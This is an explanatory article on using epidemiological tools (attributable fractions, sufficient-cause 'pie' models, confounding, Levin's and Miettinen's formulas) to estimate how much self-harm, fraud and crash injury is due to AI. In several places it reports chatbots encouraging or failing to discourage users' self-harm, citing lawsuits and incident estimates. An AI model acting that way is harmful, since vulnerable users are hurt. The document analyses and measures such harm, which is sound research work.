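# Attributing population-level harm to AI when outcomes have many causes

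## What attributing a harm to AI means

To attribute a population's harm to artificial intelligence (AI) is to estimate how much of that harm would not have occurred without AI. This question now has practical weight for road injuries, self-harm and fraud losses. All three harms are far older than AI, and each has many causes. Drivers crash because they are tired, drunk or going too fast. Depression, debt and bullying all contribute to self-harm, and swindlers were using letters and telephones before AI existed. Chatbots, voice cloning and automated driving have joined these causes, and in places they replace them. Automated driving, for example, can remove drunkenness as a cause of crashes. The estimate can therefore be negative, if AI prevented more of a harm than it caused.

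The tools for such estimates come from epidemiology, the study of who in a population falls ill or gets hurt, how often and why. Researchers developed them to study exposures such as tobacco, diet and air pollution. It would be unethical to assign people to smoke, so epidemiologists mostly observe what people already do and compare groups (National Academies, *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment*, 2025). In the 1950s, Richard Doll and A. Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers (Green, Freedman and Gordis, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, 2011).

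Researchers only recently began applying these mature methods to AI, and they have little evidence to work with. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) noted that epidemiology had established protocols for air pollution, nutrition, tobacco and social media but none for AI, and that no nationally representative survey linked people's use of AI to their health.

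### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who blames AI for a harm may be making one of several claims, each of which needs different evidence: that AI was present, that AI was associated with the harm, that AI caused one particular case, or that AI accounts for some share of all cases.

The weakest claim is that AI was present. For example, a person who self-harmed had been using a chatbot, a fraudster had drafted an email with a language model, or a car in a collision had its driver assistance switched on. Such a case is *AI-involved*, whether or not the AI made any difference. Presence becomes less informative as AI use spreads. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Even if AI had no effect on broken wrists, more than half of adults with a broken wrist would be AI users, assuming they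 use AI about as much as everyone else.

AI use and a harm are associated if the harm is more or less common among users than among non-users, by a margin larger than chance would produce. Even a large number of cases among users cannot establish this without figures for non-users. Even a solid association may have an explanation other than an effect of AI.

Attributing a particular case of harm to AI means claiming that AI was a necessary part of the combination of conditions that produced it. Plaintiffs make this kind of claim. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* concerns a mother who alleges that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* follows similar suits in San Francisco. Epidemiologists and courts call the question in these suits specific causation, as distinct from general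 causation, which is whether an exposure can cause the harm at all. Epidemiology addresses general causation. Green and colleagues consider using group studies to decide what harmed one plaintiff "beyond the limits of epidemiology", although courts have developed a body of law for doing roughly that with probabilities.

The claim about a share is that a given proportion of all the cases in a population, in a particular place and year, would not have occurred without AI. Epidemiologists call this proportion the attributable fraction. The standard example is again smoking, as recounted in Vivarium's *Measures of risk in epidemiology*, a reference page for a health-simulation project. Around 1950, Doll put lung cancer deaths in England and Wales at 11,189 and calculated that there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked, so smoking accounted for 83% of the deaths. He did not need to identify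 which deaths made up the 83%, and could not have done so. Similarly, *AI-attributable* cases are the number of cases beyond what would have occurred without AI, and the individual cases that make up that number are not identified.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. If every family now suing a chatbot company proved its case, that would establish that chatbots have caused some deaths (gross harm). It would not establish whether chatbots have increased the total number of deaths (net harm), because they may also have talked a larger number of people out of suicide. Conversely, chatbots might raise a country's rate of self-harm by 2% even if no one could show that a chatbot made the difference in any single case.

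### The basic terms and a small example

An *exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, such as daily use of a companion chatbot or being the target of an AI-written scam. The *outcome* is the harm under study, defined so that two people counting it would get the same number. Examples are an episode of self-harm within twelve months and dollars lost to impersonation fraud in a year. *Risk* is the probability that a member of a group experiences the outcome within a stated period. If 3 in every 100 teenagers who use a chatbot daily harm themselves within a year, their one-year risk of self-harm is 3%.

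The following numbers are invented. A researcher follows 5,000 teenagers for a year, 1,000 of whom talk to a chatbot every day.

| | Self-harm during the year | No self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chatbot users | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other teenagers | 60 | 3,940 | 4,000 |

The risk of self-harm is 30/1,000, or 3%, among daily users and 60/4,000, or 1.5%, among the others. The *relative risk* (RR) is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. Here it is 3% / 1.5% = 2, so daily users are twice as likely to harm themselves. An RR of 1 would mean no association, and an RR below 1 would mean that daily users had a lower risk than the others.

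The table also shows that counting cases of self-harm by chatbot use can mislead in either direction unless one divides each count by the size of its group. Of the 90 teenagers who harmed themselves, 60 were not daily users, which might seem to clear the chatbot. The other 30 were daily users, and reporting only that number, though equally accurate, might seem to implicate it.

The RR of 2 could mean that chatbots double the risk, but it could also come from *confounding*, the distortion of a comparison by a factor that affects both the exposure and the outcome. Depression is a likely confounder here, because depressed teenagers may both use chatbots more and harm themselves more. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 daily users are depressed, against 400 of the 4,000 others, and that the risk is 6% for depressed teenagers and 1% for the rest, whether or not they use chatbots. The daily users will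 then have 24 + 6 = 30 cases and the others 24 + 36 = 60. These numbers match the table and give a relative risk of 2, even though the chatbot has no effect in this example. All 30 cases among daily users are AI-involved, but none are AI-attributable.

A researcher could compare depressed users with depressed non-users and find that the association disappears, but only if the study had recorded depression. Confounding can also make AI look better than it is. Robotaxis that keep to well-mapped city streets in good weather will have fewer serious injuries per mile than cars in general, partly because of the streets and the weather.

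*Reverse causation* is an association that arises because the outcome, or its early signs, leads to the exposure. A teenager who has already begun to self-harm may start talking to a chatbot at night because there is nobody else to tell. Parikh and colleagues face this problem in a proposed study that would follow 13- to 17-year-olds for a year to see whether chatbot use precedes depression. They would admit only teenagers without a previous diagnosis. That helps, but many teenagers feel low for months before they are diagnosed, and heavy chatbot use may start during those months.

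The last term is the *comparison world*, also called the counterfactual, which is the situation without AI, or with different AI, against which one measures the actual harm. For an AI-written scam, it might be a world in which the same gang writes its own, clumsier messages and catches fewer people. The harm from AI is then only the additional loss, because the gang would have caused some of the loss anyway. The choice of comparison world is partly a matter of judgment, and it affects the answer. Vivarium similarly calls the baseline level of exposure in conventional epidemiology arbitrary. For example, the amount of self-harm attributed to chatbots may differ considerably depending on whether the alternative is a teenager with no chatbot or the same teenager with a better one.

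### Why counting incidents does not answer the question

The most accessible numbers on AI harm are counts of incidents, which several public databases compile, largely from news reports. The counts have risen steeply. They are a poor guide to how much harm AI causes, because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out, a raw count mixes at least three quantities. In simplified form:

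$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{amount of use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose that use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice the share of harms. The number of reported harms then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), although actual harm has risen by only half. Reported harms would also triple if use and reporting stayed the same and the product became three times as dangerous, so the count alone cannot show which of these happened.

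As an example, Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged an American user, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. One incident database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many separate instances of harm those entries covered, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries each described large numbers of conversations. In a second database, after they removed duplicates and composite stories, the count rose from one person to four.

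They then built an estimate from OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data instead of the news. Conversations on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third.

The estimate is not very firm, because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave worse. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight fell on their main reading, that use rose and harm per use fell. About 10% fell on harm per use having risen, and the rest was undecided. Still, the example shows that the news-based counts, which rose fourfold in one database and at least five-thousandfold in another, had little to do with the quantity of interest.

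Incident counts also miss some harms altogether. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied a database of more than 1,200 incidents and cautioned that, because the database relies on journalism, it favours incidents that attract attention. An AI companion that slowly displaces someone's friendships may do real damage without producing an event for a reporter to cover.

Even with better reporting, an incident count would not show how many people would have been harmed without AI. A perfect register of every bad chatbot response, matched to every later injury, would still include some people who would have come to harm anyway and leave out those whom a chatbot steered away from harm.

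### Who needs the estimate

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in companies, government, civil society and universities, and found that many wanted to know which harms are growing. Of the 44 who answered a questionnaire, 90% rated work of this kind as needed or greatly needed. People who work on AI risk would be expected to say this, but it is easy to name decisions that depend on such estimates.

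Regulators have to choose between restricting access to a product, requiring changes to its design and leaving it alone. An age limit on companion chatbots makes sense if the chatbots increase total self-harm, and does damage if they reduce it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and to monitor their products after sale. But Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither the Act nor its code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data.

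A health agency has to divide a fixed prevention budget among many causes of harm. If chatbots accounted for 1% of a country's self-harm, the agency might add a question about AI use to its surveys and otherwise continue with measures it knows work. If they accounted for 15%, it would need a dedicated programme. Insurers would use such estimates to set prices. A motor insurer has to decide how large a discount to give for an automated car, and a company that covers fraud losses has to decide whether voice cloning will lead to additional claims or mostly change the methods used in frauds that would have happened anyway.

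To decide whether to ship a new safeguard or withdraw a feature, a developer needs a somewhat different number: how much harm its current version causes relative to the version it could release instead. Its comparison world therefore also contains AI. Developers also hold most of the usage records that everyone else's estimates depend on. Parikh and colleagues argue that developers should be required to support independent research with these records, much as drug companies must track the effects of their medicines after sale.

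Courts may also come to want population figures. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026. A family that sues over one death has to prove something about that death, but a state that claimed compensation for harm to its residents at large would have to show how much more harm occurred than would have without the AI.

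## How several causes combine to produce one case

Estimating how many cases would disappear without AI requires an account of how AI and other causes act together in a single case. Most epidemiologists use the account Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. Earlier definitions considered causes one at a time. In 1957, for example, Abraham Lilienfeld proposed that a factor causes a disease if the disease becomes rarer when exposure to the factor does. Rothman instead described combinations of causes. An *Educational note* on types of causes reprints his definition of a sufficient cause as one that "inevitably produces the effect". It usually takes several causes together to do that.

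### Component causes and complete pies

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use a light switch to introduce the idea that several causes combine to produce one effect. Besides the switch, the light needs a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb. If a storm has brought down the lines, flicking the switch does nothing. People think of the switch as the cause because it is the last thing to change.

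A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. "Minimal" means the guarantee fails if any one condition is missing. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*. Textbooks draw the set as a circle cut into slices, so epidemiologists also call it a *causal pie*. The outcome occurs when a person has every component cause in at least one pie.

The components can act years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury leaves them with poor balance and who, years later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the shoes and the missing handrail all belong to one pie. Most outcomes have several pies. People also break hips in car crashes, for example. A component that appears in every pie is a necessary cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives Rothman's example of cholera. If every route to the disease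 includes contaminated water, the water is a necessary cause, even though not everyone who drinks it becomes ill.

Few causes are necessary in that sense. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's description of the usual kind of cause as an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". An AI-cloned voice in a telephone scam fits this description. The voice alone doesn't take anyone's money (insufficient), but a particular scam may fail without it (necessary within its pie). People also lose money to scams without cloned voices (so the pie is unnecessary). Once every slice is in place, the victim loses the money (so the pie is sufficient).

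Removing any one component prevents the case, unless the person has another complete pie. For example, a suitable diet prevents the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria can cause, even though the disorder is inherited. But removing a component does nothing for someone whose pie was already incomplete. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a skin-cancer pie made up of strong sunlight, fair skin and a genetic tendency. Sunscreen removes the sunlight, which protects some fair-skinned people but makes no difference to those without the genetic tendency. Preventing a harm that AI contributed to therefore does not necessarily require changing the AI. A bank that holds large transfers for a day may stop a voice-cloning scam as surely as a developer who blocks the cloning.

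### One hundred scam losses

Imagine that 100 people in a city lost money to scams last year, and that an all-knowing investigator has worked out which conditions each loss needed. Three of these conditions matter here: a cloned voice, which scammers used to imitate a relative; leaked personal data, from which they learned whom to imitate; and an isolated victim, who had nobody at hand to ask for a second opinion.

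| Conditions that the loss needed | Losses |
|---|---|
| Cloned voice and leaked data | 40 |
| Cloned voice and isolated victim | 20 |
| Leaked data and isolated victim | 25 |
| None of the three | 15 |
| Total | 100 |

Each pie also contains conditions that the table leaves out. The victim had savings, answered the telephone and was not suspicious that day, and the bank let the payment through. The 15 losses in the fourth row needed only conditions like these.

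Assume for now that each victim had only one complete pie. Then 60 of the 100 losses, the 40 in the first row and the 20 in the second, would not have occurred without cloned voices. The scammers may also have used a cloned voice in some of the other 40 cases. Those losses would be AI-involved, but they would have occurred anyway.

### Why one AI system can do different amounts of harm

The strength of a cause, as epidemiologists measure it, depends on how many people already have the other causes it needs to produce a case. According to Rothman and Greenland, biology determines which causes those are, but how common they are varies by population and over time.

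Suppose scammers use the same voice-cloning software to call 10,000 people in each of two cities. A call succeeds only if the scammers have the person's leaked data and catch the person at a careless moment, as one call in ten does. Other scams take money from 1% of people in each city, whether or not they receive such a call. In the first city, 40% of people have had their data leaked, so the calls add 400 losses to the 100 from other scams. In the second city, only 5% have, so the calls add 50. The relative risk is 5 in the first city and 1.5 in the second, although the software, the script and the number of calls are the same.

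A large data breach in the second city could raise its relative risk to 5 without any change in the AI. The relative risk also depends on pies that do not contain the cloned voice. If other scams in the first city took money from 4% of people instead of 1%, the calls would still add 400 losses, but the relative risk would fall from 5 to 2, because those 400 would be added to 400 other losses instead of 100.

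VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, examine causes that may act together, using a study of 215 people with bladder cancer and 191 without. The study recorded whether each person smoked and whether they carried two genetic variants. Each group was compared with non-smokers who had neither variant, using odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. Among non-smokers, the variants seemed to matter little, with odds ratios between 1.1 and 1.3. Smokers who lacked at least one of the variants had odds ratios between 2.6 and 3.4, and smokers with both had an odds ratio of 6.3. Smoking would therefore look more dangerous in a population where many people carry both variants. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.3 figure runs from 2.0 to 20.3, so the pattern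 is suggestive at best.

An estimate of AI's harm from one country, age group or year may therefore not hold in another. Randomised trials have the same limitation. Suzuki and VanderWeele, in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials*, note that a trial measures the effect of one cause amid whatever other causes its participants have. Knowing the steps through which a cause works, they argue, can give researchers more confidence that its effect will have the same direction elsewhere. Thinking in terms of causal pies should make researchers more cautious about predicting the size of that effect.

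### Response types

Most statistical work on causes starts from *potential outcomes* rather than pies. A person has one potential outcome with the exposure and another without it, and the exposure affects that person if the two differ. If the exposure and the harm are both yes-or-no, there are four possible *response types*. The names in quotation marks are traditional, and Suzuki also uses them.

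| Response type | Outcome with exposure | Outcome without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way ("doomed") | Harm | Harm |
| Harmed only if exposed ("causal") | Harm | No harm |
| Harmed only if unexposed ("preventive") | No harm | Harm |
| Never harmed ("immune") | No harm | No harm |

Nobody can observe a person's type, because each person is either exposed or not, and we see only the outcome that follows. Rates of harm can therefore hide how many people an exposure harms or protects. In an invented population Suzuki uses to show this, 39% of the exposed and 30% of the unexposed are harmed, a gap of nine percentage points. Of the exposed, 14% are harmed either way and 25% only if exposed. Suzuki sets the true effect on this group at five points, which implies that another 20% are harmed only if unexposed. Without the exposure, 34% of the group (14 + 20) would have been harmed instead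 of 39%.

If the exposure were a chatbot and the harm were self-harm, the chatbot would have harmed 25 of every 100 users and protected 20, so the gross harm would be five times the net harm. Even a perfect comparison of risks could not distinguish this chatbot from one that harmed five of every 100 users and protected none, if another 34 would have self-harmed with or without it.

The number of types grows quickly with the number of exposures. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) considers smoking and asbestos. With two exposures, each person has four potential outcomes (with neither exposure, with either one alone and with both), so there are 16 possible types. A smoker who worked with asbestos and fell ill could still belong to any of eight. People of one such type fall ill only with both exposures, people of another fall ill whenever they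 smoke, and people of a third fall ill regardless of exposure.

Pies are more detailed than response types. For a single exposure, such as a companion chatbot, there are three kinds of pie: those that include the chatbot, those that include its absence, and those to which it is irrelevant. For each kind, a person either has or lacks all the other components needed to complete a pie, which makes eight combinations. Five of these belong to the response type "harmed either way", and the other three response types correspond to one combination each.

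One of those five is a teenager who would self-harm with the chatbot, because it encourages dark thoughts, and also without it, because there would be nobody to talk to at night. Removing the chatbot breaks one pie but completes another, so it would not reduce the count of cases. It would still be wrong to say that the chatbot played no part in what happened.

VanderWeele and Richardson prove that at least one set of pies fits any response type and that, with more causes, usually more than one does. In one of their examples, three causes, A, B and C, act on one person. If exactly one of B and C is present, the person comes to harm whether or not A is present. If both B and C are present, the person comes to harm only if A is present too. A pie containing A and B explains the last case, and a pie containing A and C explains it equally well. Both explanations predict the same outcome for every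 combination of the three causes, so no experiment on those causes could decide between them.

Some patterns of harm do show that two causes act together. If a person comes to harm only when both causes are present, every possible set of pies must include one that contains both. VanderWeele and Richardson give conditions under which population data can establish that such a pie exists. Outside those conditions, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* is right that the pies are more useful for thinking about causes than for drawing conclusions from data.

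### When a person has two complete pies

The scam example assumed that each victim had only one complete pie. Suppose that ten of the 40 victims who lost money to a cloned voice and leaked data were also isolated. Scammers used a cloned voice to take their savings in March. Otherwise, another gang would have taken the money in October, using the same leaked data but no cloned voice. Cloned voices would still have had a part in 60 losses over the year, but without them there would have been only 50 fewer.

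Epidemiologists call this *redundant causation*. They distinguish etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part (60 here), from excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure (50 here).

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show how the difference affects a study. They imagine following 100 people with a certain gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people without it for 12 years. Liver cancer has two pies in this example. One contains the deletion and aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and the other contains hepatitis C and alcohol. Five people with the deletion and three without it develop cancer, a relative risk of 1.7.

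One of the five falls ill in year 4 because of the deletion, and her counterpart falls ill in year 8 because of hepatitis C and alcohol. Both count as cases at the end of the study, so the comparison shows no effect on her, even though the deletion made her ill four years earlier. Without the deletion, only two of the five would have had cancer when they did, so a relative risk that accounted for timing would be 2.5 (five divided by two). If one more of the five had been like her, the study would have found a relative risk of 1.25, although the deletion would have caused just as many of the cancers. With enough cases like hers, a study can find no effect even though the deletion causes cancer.

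Some redundancy arises by chance. Suppose an exposed person needs one more component to complete the pie that contains the exposure, and two others to complete a different pie. If 40% of people have each of the three components, independently, then 6.4% of exposed people will have both pies (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If 60% have one of the components, the figure rises to 9.6%. If the component that completes the exposure's pie also belongs to the other pie, which then needs only one more, 16% have both (0.4 × 0.4). AI harms may often involve shared components like this. Loneliness, debt and confusion leave people open to both AI-made scams and ordinary ones, so many victims of AI-made scams would probably have been victims of ordinary ones before long.

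In *How many are affected?* (2010), the epidemiologist Charles Poole doubted that any of this required pie diagrams and thought the idea simple enough to explain with potential outcomes. The woman in the example had two potential outcomes: illness in year 4 with the deletion, or in year 8 without it. Whether the investigator detects the difference depends on when the study ends. The deletion did not change her risk over two years or twelve, but it raised her risk over six.

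Poole also objected that nobody in Gatto and Campbell's example dies of any cause in 12 years. More seriously, if a complete pie guarantees the disease, the woman should have developed liver cancer again in year 8. She did not, so her second pie cannot have been complete.

Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010), in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, defended simplified examples. They considered an assumption legitimate if it could be true or if dropping it would leave the argument unchanged. Researchers often assume there is no redundancy, they added, an assumption that is never true and sometimes affects the argument. They agreed that potential outcomes can express the difference between etiologic and excess cases, but argued that only causal pies show how redundancy arises, that it is inevitable, and what makes it more or less common.

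Poole is right that two dates describe the woman's case completely, and someone who only wants to count cases with and without AI needs nothing more. The reply is stronger on prediction, because the pies give a reason to expect more redundancy among lonely people than among others, and potential outcomes alone do not. But Gatto and colleagues do not resolve the contradiction over the second cancer, which they treat as one more simplification. The usual solution is to say that the second pie *would have been* completed if the first had not been. That works for deaths, which happen once. Scam losses can recur, so the redundancy in the scam example depends on the first gang having taken everything. A victim with money left may lose some in March and more in October, in which case the cloned voice added a full loss.

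### Where the model fits badly

No real investigator knows everything that the one in the scam example does. Rothman and Greenland acknowledge that most, and sometimes all, of the components of a biological pie are unknown. Suzuki and VanderWeele write that finding every component of even one pie in one person is "beyond human reach", and that a person's pies may change from moment to moment. Researchers therefore have to compare groups to infer how many losses needed a cloned voice.

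Some methods do divide a population's cases among kinds of pie, but they need strong assumptions. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu (2023) assume that nobody completes two kinds of pie within the same very short interval. The assumption fails when two pies share a component and that component arrives last. For example, a bereavement might leave a man vulnerable, on the same day, both to a chatbot's bad advice and to despair even without that advice. Lee and Wu concede that all their assumptions are difficult to check.

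Dose is another difficulty, because a traditional pie contains only conditions that are present or absent. Rothman and Greenland consider even "smoking" too vague for a component, since the kind of tobacco, the way of inhaling and the number of years all matter. "Uses a chatbot" is vaguer still. One could replace it with "uses a chatbot for more than two hours a day", but different people will have different thresholds, and each threshold needs its own pie. Outcomes also vary in degree. If a cloned voice turns a loss of $500 into one of $5,000, the number of losses stays the same. *Sufficient Cause Interactions for Categorical and Ordinal Outcomes* (Zaidi and VanderWeele, 2021) extends the model to outcomes with several grades, such as mild, moderate and severe. This helps more with depression than with sums of money.

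Adding timing to the model makes it unwieldy. When Suzuki and colleagues took account of the order in which a person's pies would be completed, the four response types became 24 sequence types. Death complicates the model further because some outcomes cannot be measured in people who have died. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, consider a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year. Even with only one treatment and two age groups, and assuming that neither treatment nor youth ever does harm, they have to distinguish 256 types of patient. They also show that the survivors in the treated and untreated groups can be different kinds of people, so comparing them may suggest an effect on quality of life where there is none. A study of chatbots and depression would face this problem if some participants died by suicide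 before the final interview.

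## Calculating the attributable fraction

Suppose that 220 people in a city harmed themselves last year, and that 200 would have done so without chatbots. The other 20 make up 9.1% of the total, and that percentage is the attributable fraction (AF). The general definition is

$$AF = \frac{E[Y]-E[Y(0)]}{E[Y]} = 1-\frac{E[Y(0)]}{E[Y]}$$

where $Y$ is a person's actual outcome, $Y(0)$ is the outcome the same person would have in the comparison world, and $E$ stands for the average over the population. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is simply the risk. For money lost to fraud, it is dollars per person, and the definition works just as well.

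The actual and counterfactual worlds contain the same people. Definitions that compare different people can attribute harm to something that didn't cause it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* quotes one that imagines everybody having the same risk as the people in the lowest exposure category, but those people may have a low risk for some other reason. For example, people who rarely visit the doctor may have less heart disease because they are healthier to begin with, and this definition could then attribute heart disease to doctor visits.

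Nobody can observe $E[Y(0)]$, so researchers have to estimate it. The two standard formulas do this with the relative risk (RR).

### Levin's formula and Miettinen's formula

Morton Levin published his formula in 1953. Let $p$ be the share of the population that is exposed and $r$ the risk among the unexposed. The exposed then have a risk of $r \times RR$, and the average risk in the population is

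$$E[Y] = p \, r \, RR + (1-p) \, r = r\,[1+p(RR-1)]$$

Suppose that, without the exposure, the exposed people would have had the same risk as everyone else. Then $E[Y(0)]$ is just $r$. Putting both averages into the definition makes $r$ cancel:

$$AF = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

If 20% of people use a chatbot daily and their relative risk is 1.5, the attributable fraction is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. Counting cases gives the same result. In a city of 10,000, the 2,000 daily users have a 3% risk and the 8,000 others have a 2% risk, so there are 60 + 160 = 220 cases. If everyone had a 2% risk, there would be 200 cases, which is 20 fewer, or 9.1% of the 220.

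Miettinen (1974), in *Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure*, used the exposure of the cases instead. The daily users had 60 cases. With a relative risk of 1.5, they would have had 60/1.5 = 40 without the chatbot, so one third of their cases are in excess. In general, the excess share of exposed cases is $(RR-1)/RR$. Multiplying it by $p_c$, the share of all cases that are exposed, gives

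$$AF = p_c\,\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

Here $p_c$ is 60/220, or 0.273, and a third of that is again 9.1%. *Population attributable fraction*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives an example in which the relative risk is 2 and 60% of the cases are exposed, so the fraction is 30%.

Both formulas depend on how common the exposure is and how dangerous it is. If only 1% of people use an AI product, but it multiplies users' risk by 11, the attributable fraction is also 9.1%.

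Levin's formula needs $p$, which a survey of the general population can supply. Miettinen's needs data on how many of the people who came to harm were exposed, which researchers could collect by, for instance, asking hospital patients about their chatbot use. The data for Miettinen's formula are often missing. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much ill health various risks cause around the world, uses Levin's formula, according to Vivarium. Vivarium's modellers also use it, although they know it is biased.

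### Adjusted relative risks

Levin's derivation assumes that, in the comparison world, exposed people would have the same risk as everyone else. Confounding makes this assumption false, which causes the bias.

In the invented example of 5,000 teenagers, the 1,000 daily chatbot users had twice the others' risk of self-harm only because more of them were depressed. Suppose the chatbot also multiplies each daily user's risk by 1.5. The daily users then have 45 cases instead of 30, and the others still have 60, so the true attributable fraction is 15/105, or 14.3%.

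| Calculation | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| Levin's formula, crude RR of 3 | 28.6% |
| Levin's formula, adjusted RR of 1.5 | 9.1% |
| Miettinen's formula, adjusted RR of 1.5 | 14.3% |

The crude relative risk is 4.5%/1.5% = 3, which includes the effect of depression. Comparing users with non-users separately among teenagers with and without depression gives the correct figure of 1.5. Levin's formula still gives the wrong answer with this figure, because the formula is correct only if the daily users would have had the same risk as the other teenagers without a chatbot. They would have had twice the risk, so a 50% increase produces more cases among them than it would at ordinary risk. Miettinen's formula avoids the problem because it starts with the 45 cases that occurred among the users. One third of these are excess cases, whatever the users' risk would have been without a chatbot.

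A researcher who lacks data on the cases can sometimes work out $p_c$ from the crude relative risk:

$$p_c = \frac{p \, RR_{crude}}{1+p(RR_{crude}-1)}$$

In the example this is 0.6/1.4, or 43%, which matches 45 out of 105. A study that reports both relative risks therefore provides enough information to use Miettinen's formula, at least for a population similar to the one it covered.

The error can also go the other way. Flegal, in *Bias in calculation of attributable fractions using relative risks from non-smokers only*, constructed a population of 1,000 people, half of them overweight. Being overweight multiplies the risk of death by 1.2 and smoking multiplies it by 3, but overweight people smoke less. There are 162 deaths, and there would have been 150 if everyone had been normal weight, so the true fraction is 7.4%. Miettinen's formula gives that figure and Levin's gives 9.1%. The crude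 relative risk in this population is 0.8, which makes being overweight look protective.

Miettinen's formula also needs a relative risk that holds for the exposed cases. When Flegal lowered the relative risk associated with being overweight to 1.1 among smokers but kept using the non-smokers' 1.2, the formula gave 7.3% instead of the true 6.5%. Calculating the excess separately in each group and adding up the results avoids this error.

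Vivarium summarises simulations by Darrow and Steenland in which the wrong formula was usually off by 10% to 20% of the true value. The error was proportionally larger when the exposure was rare, when its relative risk was small and when confounding was strong. In the teenage example, the error is 36%. Studies of heavy chatbot use may well meet all three conditions, so the choice of formula matters more there than for smoking.

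### Odds ratios

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a relative risk, often because they used logistic regression, which produces odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If the risk is 3% among the exposed and 2% among the unexposed, the relative risk is 1.5 and the odds ratio is (3/97)/(2/98), or 1.52, a difference that hardly matters.

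When an outcome is common, the odds ratio overstates the relative risk. If 30% of heavy users and 20% of other people have symptoms of depression, the relative risk is 1.5, but the odds ratio is (30/70)/(20/80), or 1.71. With $p_c$ at 0.273, using 1.71 in Miettinen's formula gives an attributable fraction of 11.4% instead of 9.1%. This error is negligible for fatal outcomes, which are rare, but not for more common ones such as low mood, loneliness and attempted fraud.

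### Loose and strict definitions of exposure

A looser definition of exposure raises $p$ and usually lowers the relative risk. In the city of 10,000, suppose another 4,000 people use a chatbot occasionally, with no effect on them. Counting any use as exposure raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The 6,000 users have 60 + 80 = 140 cases, a risk of 2.33%, so the relative risk falls from 1.5 to 1.17. Levin's formula again gives 9.1%.

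Both inputs must therefore use the same definition of chatbot use. If an analyst takes the 60% from a national survey of any chatbot use and the 1.5 from a study of daily users, the formula gives 0.30/1.30, or 23%, which is two and a half times the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make with AI because surveys tend to measure whether people have ever used a product, while clinicians worry about people who use it for hours a day.

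A strict definition of exposure can also give the wrong fraction. Suppose that occasional use does raise the risk, from 2% to 2.5%. There are now 240 cases, 40 of them in excess, so the true fraction is 16.7%. If only daily users count as exposed, the comparison group includes 4,000 people whose risk the chatbot has already raised. The relative risk falls to 1.33 and the calculated fraction to 6.3%. Counting any use as exposure gives the right answer, because the comparison group then includes only people who don't use the chatbot.

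But a relative risk based on a loose definition of exposure applies poorly to other populations, because it depends on the mix of light and heavy users in the population studied. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a calculation by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland that applied Swedish results to the United States. Dividing people into exposed and unexposed gave an attributable fraction of 25%, while using three levels of exposure gave 15%. Similarly, a relative risk for "chatbot users" from 2024 may not apply two years later if the typical user uses chatbots more heavily by then.

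### Partial reductions in exposure

The attributable fraction compares the actual world with one in which nobody is exposed. Few policies would achieve that. The *potential impact fraction* (PIF) measures the effect of a smaller change. Let $p_i$ be the share of people at each level of exposure now, $p'_i$ the share after the change, and $RR_i$ the relative risk at that level:

$$PIF = \frac{\sum p_i RR_i-\sum p'_i RR_i}{\sum p_i RR_i}$$

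With 20% of people exposed at a relative risk of 1.5, the first sum is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.10. If a policy halves the exposure, the second sum is 1.05, and the fraction is 0.05/1.10, or 4.5%. The formula can also treat use of a safer product as a separate level of exposure. If half the daily users switch to a version with a relative risk of 1.2, the second sum is 1.07 and the policy prevents 2.7% of cases. Like Levin's formula, this one is biased if exposed and unexposed people differ on confounders.

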